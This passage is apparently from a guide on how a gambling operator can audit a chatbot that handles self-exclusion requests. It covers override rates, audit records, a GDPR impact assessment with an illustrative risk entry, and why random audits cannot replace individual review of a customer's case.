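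The override rate is the share of the software's proposed refusals that staff change. Like the platforms' reversal rates, it means little by itself, so the operator should read it alongside the results from the 20 planted chats. A low rate is reassuring if the reviewers find nearly all the planted requests, but not if they find only half.

Counting mistaken pauses and the time staff take to lift them is also useful, because an operator could otherwise improve all four measures by suspending everyone who opens a chat.

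### Records to keep

British operators must keep a register of excluded customers with their names, addresses and account details. The Gambling Commission advises them to keep these records for as long as they are needed for the exclusion procedures, which can mean the chosen exclusion period plus seven years. Operators create the records only once an exclusion exists, so the records don't cover customers whose requests went missing.

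For automated decisions, the ICO draft recommends a system that produces an audit trail of the key decision points. If the system considered alternatives, the organisation should understand why it did not prefer them. For a self-exclusion chat, the record would contain:

- the customer's original messages, with times
- the meaning the software assigned, its score, and the next likeliest meaning
- the version of the model and the instructions it was running on
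- every pause, exclusion or refusal, and the account system's own confirmation
- the name of any reviewer, what they looked at, what they changed and why

The model version matters because suppliers update language models, and the operator may be unable to reproduce a mistake six months later. The operator also has to keep unflagged chats so that it can audit them and search them after a complaint, but data protection law limits how long it may keep them. A year looks defensible because some customers complain late. Deleting chats after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence in a case like Miss H's.

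### What goes into the impact assessment

Article 35 of both the EU and UK GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. Examples include extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects, and large-scale use of health data. A chatbot that handles self-exclusion requests could fit either description, so an operator would be unwise to skip the assessment.

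The document must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures against those risks. Where appropriate, the operator must also seek the views of those people or their representatives. People who have excluded themselves, or a charity that supports them, could point out wordings that developers would not think of.

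Most impact assessments describe risks in words such as "low" or "medium". The checks above allow an operator to be more precise. An entry for the invented month, with the second detector and the random audit both in place, could read:

> Risk 4 is that the chatbot does not recognise a self-exclusion request and the customer carries on gambling. In March it recognised 291 requests. The second detector marked 400 other chats, and staff found 8 more requests in them. Staff read a random 500 of the remaining 9,209 chats and found none. We can be 95% confident that no more than about 55 requests remain undetected, assuming that staff recognised every request they read. The 8 customers lost £2,150 between their first message and the block. We have contacted all of them. In April we will read 1,000 random chats, and we will repeat the launch tests before any change of model.

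Only one request remains in this example, but the operator cannot know that, so the figure it can honestly report is "no more than about 55". A regulator can also check that figure against the records.

The assessment should cover the checks themselves. In random audits, staff read private messages from people who made no request, and some of those messages will mention debt or illness. Staff don't need names to decide whether a message is a request, so the operator can hide them until a chat needs action. Article 35 also requires a review when the risk changes, and a new model or a new language is a good reason for one. If the operator can't reduce a high risk, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

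### Why an audit can't replace individual review

A random audit of 500 chats has about a 5% chance of including the chat of any one of the nine customers whose requests the chatbot missed. Spot checks don't count as human intervention because a customer can't ask to be in the sample. Even if her chat is selected, a reviewer may not read it until weeks later. A customer who wants to contest a refusal needs a person to look at her own case, however well the chatbot performs on average.

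Individual review, by contrast, never reaches customers who don't know that anything went wrong. When an audit finds such a customer, staff should treat her message as a valid self-exclusion request from the day she sent it. They should pause the account, contact her to confirm the exclusion, explain what happened, and work out what she has lost since then. If they only pass her message to the developers, the chatbot may improve for later customers, but she can still bet.
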